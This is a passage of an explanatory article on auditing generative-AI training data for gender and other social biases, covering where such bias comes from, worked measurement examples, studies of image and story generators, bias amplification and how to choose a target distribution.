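# Checking training data for bias in generative AI

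## What a data bias check is and when it is done

In a data bias check, developers measure how groups of people appear in a dataset, compare the result with a stated target, and may change the dataset in response. Here, the dataset is the text, images, audio or video from which a generative AI model learns, known as training data. A generative model is a program that produces new material of the kind it learned from, such as a chatbot that writes text or an image generator that turns a written request into a picture. During training, software adjusts a very large number of the model's internal values until its output fits the patterns in the examples. Those patterns include which people appear, how often, and alongside what. For example, if most pictures captioned "doctor" show men, the model learns that pattern too.

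### From collected data to a released model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes building a generative AI model as a series of stages that overlap in practice. In the first stage, developers collect an immense number of examples from across the internet, and they choose them partly for convenience. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) mentions researchers who took text from Reddit and Twitter because those sites were easier to copy from than Facebook or LinkedIn, a choice that makes it hard to know who is missing from the data.

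Developers then curate the data they have collected by selecting, filtering, deduplicating and mixing it. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge but unrefined behaviour. Post-training shapes that behaviour, for instance by training the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples or by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Then they build the model into a product, release it and keep monitoring it.

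The data bias check is done after curation and before pretraining. Filtering can change who is represented in the data, so a check on the raw collection alone would describe a different dataset from the one used for training. After pretraining, the model has already learned any biases in the data.

### Why check before training

One reason to check data before training is the cost of fixing problems afterward. The research group Epoch AI, in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5. A developer who finds a gap in the data after such a run can leave it, patch the model, or pay for more training. The World Economic Forum's *Presidio AI Framework* (2024) uses the software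 engineering term "shift left" for putting safeguards at the earliest stage where they work. It gives the example of a person who uses a legal right to have personal information deleted from a model, in which case the creator may have to retrain it.

When a team discovers bias late, users are harmed too. Google's PAIR, a research group on people and AI, uses the term "data cascades" for data faults whose effects appear later. In its hypothetical example, a team trains a plant-identification app mostly on North American plants because a labelled dataset was already available, and learns of the problem when users in South America report errors.

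Retraining matters partly because evidence suggests that developers often cannot easily remove a pattern once a model has learned it. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. The tests used pairs of sentences in which one fits a stereotype and the other does not, such as one describing Italy as full of lazy people and one describing it as full of diligent people, and recorded which sentence each model assigned a higher probability. In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply within the first 6.82% of pretraining, then stayed roughly level through post-training. Preferences also tended to be stronger where the stereotyped words occurred together more often in the pretraining text. Post-training changed some preferences,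 but not in a consistent direction. The preference for stereotypes about professions grew by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5, but shrank by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters (the internal values set in training), so the results may not apply to the leading systems, which are much bigger.

Other work seems to show a larger effect from post-training. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How far can bias go?*, found that the base model OLMo 7B largely mirrored the gender balance of occupations in its pretraining data, while the versions with further training departed from it. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, offer a way to reconcile the two findings. When asked to write stories about workers whose gender was not stated, models made the workers women more often after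 post-training, across occupations, but the base model's occupational stereotypes persisted. In a hypothetical example, women might go from 10% to 20% of the engineers and from 75% to 85% of the nurses, which raises the average but leaves the 65-point gap between the two jobs unchanged.

Later fixes can also cause new problems. According to *Aligned but Blind* (2025), training a model in ways that suppress a sensitive concept such as race can reduce its ability to detect bias and so increase implicit bias. *Pristine Models* (Rajan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out that single units inside an image generator's network contribute to several unrelated concepts, so an edit aimed at one can damage others, and the risk grows with the number of concepts to remove. The paper is concerned with removing weapons and copyrighted characters. A stereotype is probably even harder to remove, because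 it is a tendency in how the model draws ordinary things rather than a distinct object.

None of this proves that changing the data beforehand works reliably. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that how pretraining data is curated greatly affects a system's capabilities and tendencies. The evidence on social bias is more mixed. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that differed only in their data recipe and found that the overall profile of biases stayed similar. Leaving out Reddit brought gender scores closer to neutral but moved race scores in opposite directions on two tests. The main reason to check early is that problems are cheapest to find then, and it is the only point at which the developer still has every remedy available.

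### Where bias in the data comes from

"The data is biased" can mean several things, and they call for different remedies. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) distinguishes seven sources of harm in the life of a machine-learning system, three of which arise while people produce the data.

**Historical bias** exists even when sampling and measurement are perfect, because the world is unequal. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), an earlier version of the framework, uses image search as an example. Women were 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives in 2018. A set of pictures with the same share would be accurate, but no one can determine by measurement whether results for "CEO" should match it. Google changed its results to show more women.

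**Representation bias** occurs when a dataset contains too few examples of some group of people or places that the model will be used on. Of the 1.2 million labelled images in ImageNet, a widely used dataset, about 45% came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Models trained on it were worse at recognising, for example, bridegrooms in pictures from Pakistan or India. Representation bias can occur even when sampling is fair, because a group that makes up 5% of the population also makes up 5% of a perfect sample, and that may be too few examples to learn from.

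**Measurement bias** occurs when labels don't accurately record what they are supposed to, or are less accurate for some groups than for others. Medical datasets often use "diagnosed with a condition" to mean "has the condition", although doctors miss the condition more often in some groups. In an image generator's training data, the captions are the labels. If people caption pictures of women doctors as "nurse", a search of the dataset for "doctor" will miss those pictures, and the model will learn the wrong word for the women in them.

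Suresh and Guttag show why the diagnosis matters with two imaginary colleagues. One has a model that misses heart attacks in women, and it improves when she adds records of more women who had heart attacks. The other has a model that rates women's job applications too low. Adding more women doesn't help him, because the model learns to copy flawed human ratings, and the new records come with the same sort of ratings. The remaining four sources arise from how developers build, test and deploy the model, so the finished product can still harm people even if its dataset passes every check.

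### Two kinds of harm

A model causes allocative harm when it denies someone a resource, such as a loan or a job. Generative models more typically cause representational harm, which concerns how they depict people. Data bias checks look for two forms of representational harm.

Stereotyping means that outputs tie a group to a trait, a role or a kind of behaviour. Misrepresentation means that outputs give a false picture of who exists or what they do, as when a generator almost never puts a wheelchair user in a crowd, or draws nearly every doctor as a man. Smith and colleagues call the complete failure to recognise a group "erasing" and treat it as an extreme form of stereotyping. It is better to check for misrepresentation and stereotyping separately, because they appear differently in the data. Misrepresentation concerns representation, or how often a group appears, while stereotyping concerns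 association, or what the group appears with. For example, one generator could draw women as half of all doctors but show every one of them holding a child, while another could draw very few women doctors but show them doing the same things as the men.

### The five steps of a check

Suppose a team has 1,000 captioned pictures of doctors for training an image generator, and 250 show women and 750 show men. All the figures in this example are invented.

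The team needs a target, because 25% is neither biased nor unbiased on its own. Maghool and Ceravolo (2026) argue in *The Gold in Bias* that bias has meaning only relative to some goal or reference. The team might aim for half, or for the share of women among doctors in the country where it will sell the product, say 40%. It should choose the target before counting, or it will be tempted to adopt whichever one the data already meets.

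Pictures come without a gender field, so the team has to identify the groups another way. It can search the captions for words such as "woman" or "she", pay people to look at the pictures, or run a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories. People and classifiers can only label perceived gender, which is judged from appearance and not confirmed by the doctor in the picture. Labelling mistakes also distort the count. If the pictures show 250 women and 750 men, a classifier that mislabels 20% of the women as men and 2% of the men as women would count 200 + 15 = 215 women, or 21.5% instead of 25%.

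To measure representation, the team calculates the share of women, which is 250 / 1,000 = 25%. If the pictures are a random sample from a much larger collection, the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 1,000), about 1.4 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 22% and 28%. To measure association, the team might count captions that mention a child. If it finds 50 among the women (20%) and 60 among the men (8%), captions mention a child two and a half times as often for women doctors as for men.

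*Compare with a threshold.* The team needs a rule for how large a gap it will tolerate, for instance 5 percentage points either way. The dataset fails on both targets, by different margins:

| Target share of women | Gap | Actual share ÷ target | Pictures of women to add | Or pictures of men to remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −15 points | 0.63 | 250 | 375 |
| 50% | −25 points | 0.50 | 500 | 500 |

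Once it finds a gap, the team can add pictures, remove pictures, make some count for more in training (reweighting), or leave the data alone and record the gap. After any change it should measure again, because fixing one number can worsen another. Suppose the team reaches its target of 40% women by adding 250 pictures of women from a stock-photo library, and half of the new captions mention a child. Children now appear with 175 of the 500 women, or 35%, up from 20% before the change and compared with 8% of the men, so the added pictures have strengthened the stereotype.

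### How this differs from checking a table

Most formal definitions of fairness came from work on decisions such as lending and hiring, where the data is a table. In Suresh and Guttag's loan example, each row is a person, with columns for income, occupation, debt history and whether the person received or repaid a loan. If the table also has a column for gender, the check is mostly arithmetic. If 120 of 400 women and 300 of 600 men received loans, the approval rates are 30% and 50%, a ratio of 0.6. The groups and the outcome can be counted directly, but the analyst still has to decide what ratio is acceptable, and the columns may suffer from measurement bias.

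Data for generative models has no column for a person's group and none for an outcome. Maghool and Ceravolo contrast the task-specific data of traditional systems with the internet-scale text and images of generative ones, which carry few labels or none. Somebody has to infer the groups, which introduces errors. There is no single outcome to compare, since users may ask the finished model for a doctor, a criminal, a love story or a job reference. The team has to guess beforehand which occupations, words and settings will matter, and a count of doctors does not measure how judges or cleaners are represented.

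## How skewed data leads to stereotyped and unrepresentative outputs

National statistics record how many women and men do each job, so pictures of people at work are a convenient test of a model's outputs. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) compared four versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators that anyone can download. They used each version to generate 100 pictures for each of 20 occupations, 8,000 in all, from five gender-neutral prompts such as "a photo of a nurse". They then used a program called DeepFace to label each person as a man or a woman by appearance, and compared the shares of men and women with US workforce figures for 2023. The four versions came out between 2022 and 2024, so they are old, although the third, SDXL, is still widely used.

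### Pictures of people at work

Across the 20 occupations, women hold about half of the jobs on average, but they appeared in only 23.6% of the pictures. The gap was widest for social workers, 82% of whom are women in the US, compared with 22% of those that Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew. Women are 48% of scientists but made up between 1% and 18% of those that the four versions drew.

| Version | Men in all pictures | Women: gap from workforce, all 20 jobs | Gap in the 10 jobs historically done by women | Gap in the 10 jobs historically done by men |
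|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 77.0% | −27.1 points | −41.1 | −13.1 |
| SD 2.1 | 77.3% | −27.6 | −39.8 | −15.4 |
| SDXL | 81.0% | −31.2 | −45.9 | −16.5 |
| SD 3 Medium | 70.1% | −20.4 | −26.0 | −14.8 |

(The last column follows from the two before it, because each group has ten jobs.) SDXL was more skewed than the versions before it. SD 3 Medium was the least skewed overall, but its improvement over SD 1.5 came entirely from jobs such as teaching and social work. It still drew 98% of pilots as men. DeepFace labelled 59.1% of all people as white and 0.7% as Indian. The white share rose from 56.7% in the oldest version to 62.0% in the newest.

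The models drew men in 57.6% of the pictures for jobs historically done by women. This looks more like a general tendency to draw men than a simple exaggeration of stereotypes, which would have made almost every social worker a woman. It is unclear how far to trust this result, because Gupta and Brown found that SDXL drew about 60% of nurses as women, while *ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) reported 99% for the same model. The two teams worded their requests differently and used different labelling programs. Gupta and Brown also ran every version at 512 × 512 pixels, a quarter of the area SDXL was designed for, and compared only 50 of DeepFace's labels with a person's judgement (48 agreed). The results are similar for jobs that men mostly do. Programmers and construction workers were 97–100% men in Gupta and Brown's study, as were carpenters and politicians in *ContextBias*.

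Commercial generators vary more. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, Contreras (2025) gave 13 of them the same 75 requests in July 2025. Multimodal models handle more than one kind of material, in this case text and images. The group included OpenAI's GPT Image 1 and Google's Imagen 4, both now more than a year old. In jobs done mostly by men, the US workforce was 81.1% male, but 93.0% of the pictures showed men. In mixed jobs, men made up 49.8% of the workforce and 68.3% of the pictures, and in jobs done mostly by women, 17.0% of the workforce and 22.5% of the pictures. Contreras interprets the last pair as a shortage of men, but 22.5% is more than 17.0%, so on average the models drew too many men in all three groups.

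Contreras also scored each model by comparing how far its pictures and the actual workforce were from an even gender split. Amazon's Nova Canvas drew 64% men in male-dominated jobs, 14 points from an even split, while the workforce is 31.1 points from it, so the pictures were 55% less skewed. They were 62% less skewed in female-dominated jobs, and the average of the two gives Nova Canvas its score of −58.5%. Runway's Gen-4 had the highest score, +43.8%, because it drew 96% men in male-dominated jobs and 4% in female-dominated ones. Yet Gen-4 also had the lowest overall share of men, 46.7%. Because that is close to half, a test that only counted men and women across all the pictures would have ranked the most stereotyped model as one of the fairest.

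Each of these shares is based on about 25 pictures, so small differences between models mean little. Contreras also works for Aymara, the company that makes the testing tool. Still, the gap between Nova Canvas and Gen-4 is too large to dismiss for either reason. It shows that a commercial model can be less skewed than the workforce, but not that better data is the cause. Contreras thinks the most likely explanation is that software around the model rewrites users' requests or filters the results.

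### Stories about animals and people

A model writing a story can leave a character's gender unstated, which is rarely possible in a picture of a person. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked six language models from 2024 and 2025 to continue a line in which a talking animal says it must go somewhere. They varied the animal (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit) and the destination, collected 23,800 stories, and recorded the pronouns used for the animal. They compared these with 1,327 people's answers to a nearly identical task.

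| Writer | No gender given | Masculine | Feminine | Masculine share where gender is given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 78% |
| Mistral Medium | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 97% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 97% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 75% |

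Overall, 2.2% of the models' stories had a feminine animal. The people in the comparison were readers of a data journalism site, so they do not represent the general public, and their stories were all about an animal going to a river. Of the models' river stories, 2.8% had a feminine animal, about a fifth of the share in the people's stories.

In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Melanie Walsh, the study's senior author, suggests that developers have erased female characters by using neutral wording to avoid gender bias. The table supports only part of this. OLMo 3 avoided gender most often, but when it assigned one, its balance of male and female animals was close to that of the human writers. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 avoided gender least and still produced almost no female animals, so neutral wording can't be the main cause of the masculine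 default. Children's books are a plausible source, since Walsh earlier found that most of the common animals in 300 popular ones were usually male.

Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, looked at a much wider range of traits. They tested 23 models, some of them from early 2026, in ten languages. Each request fixed one trait of the main character, such as a religion or an income level, and placed the character in one of 36 situations, such as a job interview. Three language models then read each of the roughly 650,000 stories and recorded which other traits the writer had added. The team looked for pairs of traits with a high "lift":

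lift(a, b) = P(b given a) / P(b)

For example, if 5% of all characters work in finance but 15% of Jewish characters do, the lift is 3. Le Jeune and colleagues kept statistically significant pairs with a lift of at least 2, which left 1,580 associations. They then asked 247 people in the UK which ones reinforce harmful stereotypes. Each model produced 20 to 45 associations that the raters judged harmful. Twelve of the 23 models linked Jewish characters with finance, and all 23 linked non-binary characters with the arts. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

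Roughly half of the harmful associations a model produced appeared in at most two of the ten languages. In English, for instance, models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated. The team suggests that models pick up such associations from text in each language. If so, checking only the English data would miss those learned from other languages. The raters, nearly 90% of them white, may not have recognised stereotypes from other countries, so the counts are probably too low.

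Lift can never exceed 1 / P(b). If a model made 60% of all its characters men, the highest possible lift for "man" would be 1.67, below the cut-off. The method can therefore miss a general overrepresentation of men, even though it finds stereotypes about particular groups.

### From frequencies to outputs

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and during pretraining it incurs a penalty that is larger when it gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. Suppose that after passages about a doctor of unstated gender, the training text continues with "he" 60% of the time and "she" 40%. If the model gives "he" the probability q, its average penalty is

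−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

The penalty is smallest, at 0.673, when q is 0.6. A model that gave both words even odds would have a slightly higher penalty of 0.693. Pretraining therefore pushes the model to copy the frequencies in its data, whether or not they are fair or match the real world.

If the software chooses a word at random according to the model's probabilities, about 60 stories in 100 will have a male doctor. If it always chooses the more likely word, all 100 will, even though the model has learned the 60% correctly. The first pronoun usually determines the doctor's gender for the rest of the story, because a model that has written "he" will keep using it.

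Most chatbots use something between these two rules. A setting called temperature (T) raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales them to add up to 1:

| Temperature | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of "he" | 55% | 60% | 69% | 84% | 100% |

Finkley and colleagues found that temperature made little difference to the gender of the animals. The formula predicts this for most of their tests, which used temperatures between 0.75 and 1.25. A 60% chance of "he" at a temperature of 1 only rises to 63% at 0.75 and falls to 58% at 1.25. The strong masculine default in the stories probably comes from the probabilities the model learned in training rather than from how the software picks words.

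A model's outputs reflect frequencies in contexts that resemble the request. A model trained on equal numbers of women and men can still learn that engineers are men if the women appear mostly in other contexts. In LAION-400M, a large public set of captioned images, the contexts in which women and men appear predict 60–70% of the gender bias in models trained on it. Post-training can shift the probabilities again, which may be why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote masculine animals so much more often than its GPT-4o. Outsiders can't confirm this, because OpenAI may also have changed the pretraining data.

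Image generators such as Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise added to training pictures, using the captions as a guide. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the user's request. The request "a photo of an engineer" doesn't specify the person's gender, so the starting noise and the learned patterns determine it. Over many pictures, the gender proportions therefore tend to reflect those in the training data.

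Image models can repeat a learned stereotype even when the request describes an unrelated setting. Kolli and colleagues used four models to generate 66,240 pictures of people in 92 roles. Some requests named only the role, while others added an unrelated setting and activity. Nurses were women in 99% of the pictures from every model, and the share of women varied by at most 5 percentage points between the types of request. The unrelated settings changed the scenery and framing much more than the person. Adding varied settings to a request is therefore unlikely to make the people shown more representative.

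### Do models amplify the bias in their data?

Bias amplification means that outputs are more skewed than whatever they are compared with. Many image generators clearly amplify bias relative to the workforce, but it is harder to tell whether they amplify the skew in their own training data. A developer who raises women's share of the engineers in that data to 40% should get about 40% in the outputs if the model copies its data, but would have to raise the share further if the model amplifies the skew.

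Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. Both models are from 2022, but their training data, a collection of captioned web images called LAION, is public, so the team could measure both sides. For each of 62 occupations, they took 500 training pictures whose captions named the occupation and generated 500 new pictures from each of four short prompts. A classifier labelled perceived gender in both sets. With T as the percentage of women in the training pictures and G as the percentage in the generated ones, they calculated

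amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Women appeared in 25% of the training images of engineers but only 10% of the generated ones, so the gap from an even 50% split grew by 15 points, from 25 to 40. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average increase over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points, so the model seemed to make its data's skew considerably worse.

Most of that gap disappears when the outputs are compared only with training images whose captions, like the prompts, don't state a gender. 59.5% of the captions do state one, and people are more likely to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions stated it for 68% of the women mechanics and only 30% of the men. If 100 training pictures of mechanics showed 20 women and 80 men, those rates would leave about 6 of the women and 56 of the men with captions that don't mention gender. Women would be 20% of all the mechanics but only about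 10% of those whose captions resemble the request "a photo of a mechanic". For engineers, the measured share of women among captions without gender words was 10%, the same as in the outputs.

Seshadri and colleagues repeated the calculation with closer and closer matches between captions and prompts:

| Comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 points |
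| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Captions worded like the prompts and without gender words | 4.35 |
| The captions themselves used as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure understates the amplification, because many of those captions state a gender and the model nearly always follows it. For captions that don't state one, amplification was 2.05 points. Some of the 4.35 points in the row above remains unexplained, and that figure depends heavily on wording: it was 1.11 points for "a photo of the face of" someone and 8.72 for "a portrait photo of" someone. The averages also leave out every occupation in which the skew changed direction between data and outputs, so they can't rule out a general shift towards men like the one Gupta and Brown report.

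Whatever the cause, a person who asks for an engineer still gets a woman only 10% of the time. Based on the study, a data check should use the share of women among engineers whose captions contain no gender words. That share is a better forecast than the share among all engineers, because most users write short requests that leave gender out. A team that finds 25% women among all the engineers in its training data might expect roughly the same from the finished model and be badly wrong.

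Part of the remaining amplification may come from the settings used to generate the pictures. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, kept trained diffusion models fixed and changed only these settings. One of them is the guidance scale, which controls how closely a picture follows the request. At each step the model makes one prediction with the request and one without it, and the software exaggerates the difference:

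guided prediction = prediction with request + w × (prediction with request − prediction without it)

A simplified calculation shows how this can strengthen a stereotype. Suppose pictures vary only by gender, and men are 70% of lawyers and 50% of all people in the data. Guidance then multiplies the odds of drawing a lawyer as a man by 70/30 each time w goes up by 1. The share of men is 70% at w = 0, 84% at w = 1 and 93% at w = 2. Real pictures vary in many ways at once, so the actual effect won't match these numbers exactly, but skew also increased with guidance in the experiments. In a model trained on faces where nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men, low guidance made the outputs less skewed than the data and high guidance made them more skewed.

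The number of noise-removal steps also affected the skew. When the team asked Stable Diffusion 2.1, the 2022 model, for a portrait photo of a lawyer, the share of men varied between 94.9% and 98.7%. More steps generally meant more men, even though the data and the model stayed the same. Picture quality stopped improving well before the skew stopped growing, so a developer could use fewer steps with little loss of quality. But even the best setting produced about 95% men, so changing the settings alone cannot correct a skew of this size.

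Roos and colleagues conclude that amplification is not a fixed property of a model, since the same model's outputs can be more or less biased than its training data. A claim that a generator amplifies bias by some number of points means little without the prompts, the settings and the baseline. On the evidence from Stable Diffusion, a model's own amplification is probably a few points on average when the captions match the prompts, much less than early comparisons suggested. Nobody outside the companies can run the same test on GPT Image 1 or Nova Canvas, because their training data is not public.

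### Stereotypes behind acceptable answers

Some of the models that produce these stories do very well on standard bias tests. Le Jeune and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.7% on BBQ, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions about social groups. Recognising a stereotype in a question is evidently a different skill from leaving it out of a story, and a model can answer acceptably while retaining the associations it learned from its data.

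Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, looked for stereotyped associations in the intermediate steps that reasoning models write before they answer. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time people as they sort words into paired categories. Someone who sorts faster when "women" is paired with "family" than with "career" probably associates women with family. Instead of timing the models, Lee and Lai counted the tokens (words or parts of words) in their intermediate steps.

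o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B consistently used more tokens when the pairing went against the usual association. Lee and Lai take this as a sign that information that contradicts a stereotype needs more processing. The pattern was reversed or inconsistent in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, probably because its safety mechanisms flagged or rejected the sensitive pairings. All five models are from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

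The token counts may be a poor measure of a model's effort. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes research in which removing half of a model's written steps barely affected its performance, so the steps may have little to do with the answer. Extra tokens might only mean that a pairing is rare in the training text. That would still reflect the data's frequencies, but it wouldn't show that the model treats anyone unfairly.

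*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measures bias in models' answers. In its word association test, a model matches each word in a list to one of two groups. The score adds the proportions of stereotypical matches in the two categories of words and subtracts 1. For example, a model that matched 80% of career words to men and 70% of family words to women would score 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5, while one with no preference would score 0. Models trained to avoid openly biased statements still showed significant bias on such indirect tests. Letting them reason before they answered reduced this bias only in some cases.

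## Deciding what the data should represent

When Amazon's Nova Canvas drew people in male-dominated jobs, the share of men was lower than in the actual workforce but higher than half. Whether training data overrepresents a group likewise depends on the comparison, so a check needs a target distribution, meaning the group shares that a team wants its data to have. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) adds that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population without knowing the population's distribution.

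### What "representative" means

Developers often say they want representative data, but the word has several meanings, which call for different datasets. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace one meaning to the Norwegian statistician Anders Nicolai Kiaer, who proposed in the 1890s surveying an "approximate miniature" of the population instead of counting everyone. If the miniature matched the population on every characteristic, one dataset would serve every purpose.

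Chasalow and Levy consider such a match impossible. Even a few characteristics divide a dataset into many small groups. In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) built a miniature of California's workers using three age bands, two sexes and nine racial categories, which make 54 combinations. Native Americans are 0.9% of those workers, so a miniature of 1,000 pictures would have nine pictures of Native Americans to cover six combinations of age and sex, before considering occupation or disability. A team therefore has to choose the few characteristics that its target will cover.

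Choosing what the data should represent can hide an exclusion. In 1929 Robert and Helen Lynd published *Middletown*, a study of Muncie, Indiana. They had picked the city to be "as representative as possible" of American life, but also for its small Black and foreign-born population, and they left Black residents out of their results. Many people who heard about the book from newspapers or at church took it as a description of the whole country. Chasalow and Levy conclude that the word "representative" is rarely enough by itself, and that anyone who uses it should say in what way and to what extent.

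Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard distinguish reflection from coverage. A sample reflects a population if each group has the same share in both. It covers the population if it includes every relevant group, whatever the shares. They read 108 papers that introduced datasets at NeurIPS 2021, a large machine-learning conference. Of these papers, 61% used the idea of coverage, 14% used the idea of a miniature of the population, and 9% asserted without support that their data was representative.

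The two goals can conflict, so "fair" and "representative" may require different data. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard trained simple models to predict Californians' incomes from census survey data, using samples of 31,306 people. One sample was a miniature of the population, while another, a coverage sample, deliberately included more people with unusual combinations of characteristics. With the coverage sample, a measure of how much predicted incomes depended on whether a person was white or Native American fell by about a third, from 0.240 to 0.164. A second fairness measure, which allows for people's actual incomes, also improved, but the average error over the whole population rose by 5%. The sizes of these effects won't carry over to image generators, because these models predicted only one number per person. The same conflict can still arise, because in a dataset of fixed size every extra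 example of a small group takes the place of an example from a large one.

### Four possible targets

In the earlier example, 250 of 1,000 pictures of doctors showed women. The result of the check depends on the target (all the figures are again invented):

| Target | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The population as it is | 40% women, the assumed workforce share | 15 points short |
| Equal shares | 50% women | 25 points short |
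| Enough examples of every group | At least 300 pictures of each gender | 50 pictures of women short |
| Shares that depend on place or request | 60% women for one country, almost none for a hospital in 1850 | 35 points short for the country, far too many women for the hospital |

The best argument for matching the data to the population is accuracy. The target comes from public statistics, so outsiders can check it and can't easily accuse the team of making the data reflect the world it would prefer. The team still has to decide which population to match, because the share of women differs among doctors in the country where the product is sold, doctors worldwide and doctors twenty years ago.

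The main objection is that an accurate record of an unequal past can help perpetuate the inequality. Chasalow and Levy describe how American life insurers in the 1880s charged Black customers the same price as white ones for two-thirds of the benefit. The insurers cited census figures that did show higher death rates among Black Americans soon after the end of slavery, and argued that the difference would be permanent. The historian Dan Bouk calls this "fatalizing". Activists campaigned against the practice and won anti-discrimination laws in several Northern states. A picture of a doctor does far less damage than an unfair insurance policy, but a model trained to match the demographics of today's workforce will keep reproducing them after the workforce has changed.

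Equal shares avoid this, need no statistics and suit some tests. SynthBio, a set of artificial biographies, was made more balanced by gender and nationality than the real biographies it was modelled on, so that researchers could test models on a more even population as well as on the actual one. However, equal shares can give a false picture of who does a job. They also depend on how the team defines the groups. With nine racial categories, each gets 11.1%, so Native Americans would go from 0.9% of the Californian data to 11.1%. Merging two of the categories would change every group's target. Balancing several characteristics at once is harder still. Researchers could balance the pictures of people in ImageNet for only one attribute at a time, because combinations such as race and gender left too few pictures.

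Setting a minimum number of examples for each group addresses a different failure, in which the model draws a group badly or hardly at all because the training data contains too few examples of it. There is no general rule for how many are enough, so the team has to find out by testing. Because generative models tend to copy the frequencies in their data, oversampling a group to reach the minimum may make it appear too often in the outputs.

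To include more people from small groups without inflating those groups' share of the results, survey researchers interview extra members and give each of their answers less weight. A team collecting training data can do the same. Suppose a group makes up 1% of doctors, so a proportional set of 1,000 pictures would contain 10 of the group. The team can collect 200 instead and give each one-twentieth of the normal weight in training. The group keeps its 1% share of the total weight, and the model sees 200 different people, although it learns less from each picture.

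The last target, shares that vary with place or request, is the closest to what users want. Someone in Lagos who asks for a doctor probably doesn't want results that match the American workforce, and someone who asks for a doctor in 1850 wants historical accuracy. But this target requires separate shares for every combination of job, country and period that matters. The captions must also mention the place and period, or the model can't learn which shares go with which request. Local accuracy also has the same drawback as national accuracy, because users in a country with very few women doctors would see very few of them.

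For a general image generator, the easiest choice to defend is probably to match each group's share of the population, with a minimum count for every group and separate targets for historical scenes. A team can also make a reasonable case for equal shares, as long as it presents them as a goal rather than a description of the world.

### Measuring the distance from a target

Many developers skip this choice and just call their data diverse. In *Position*, Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024) reviewed 135 image and text datasets that their creators presented as diverse, and found that only 52.9% explicitly justified the need for diversity. Some creators confused diversity with size, assuming that more data must be more varied. Others confused it with the absence of bias, but a dataset can include every group and still be biased, for example by showing one group mostly in mugshots. A Twitter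 dataset that drew on six English-speaking countries left out others, such as Botswana and Singapore. Zhao and colleagues recommend a definition concrete enough to test. For instance, one team defined diversity by geography and employed photographers in 63 countries.

Once the team has a target, it can put a number on the gap. If pᵢ is the share of group i in the data and tᵢ is its target share, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

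distance = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − tᵢ|

The distance is 0 when the shares match exactly and 1 when the data contains only groups that the target leaves out. For the doctors it is ½ × (|0.25 − 0.40| + |0.75 − 0.60|) = 0.15, the 15 points in the table above. The sum is halved because it counts each mismatch twice, once as a surplus in one group and once as a shortage in another. The distance is therefore the fraction of the dataset that the team would have to swap to match the target.

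With three groups the formula is more useful, because there is no longer a single gap to read off. Suppose the population is 60% group A, 30% group B and 10% group C, and the team is comparing two datasets:

| | A | B | C | Distance from population | Distance from equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 10 points | 36.7 points |
| Dataset 2 | 60% | 40% | 0% | 10 points | 33.3 points |

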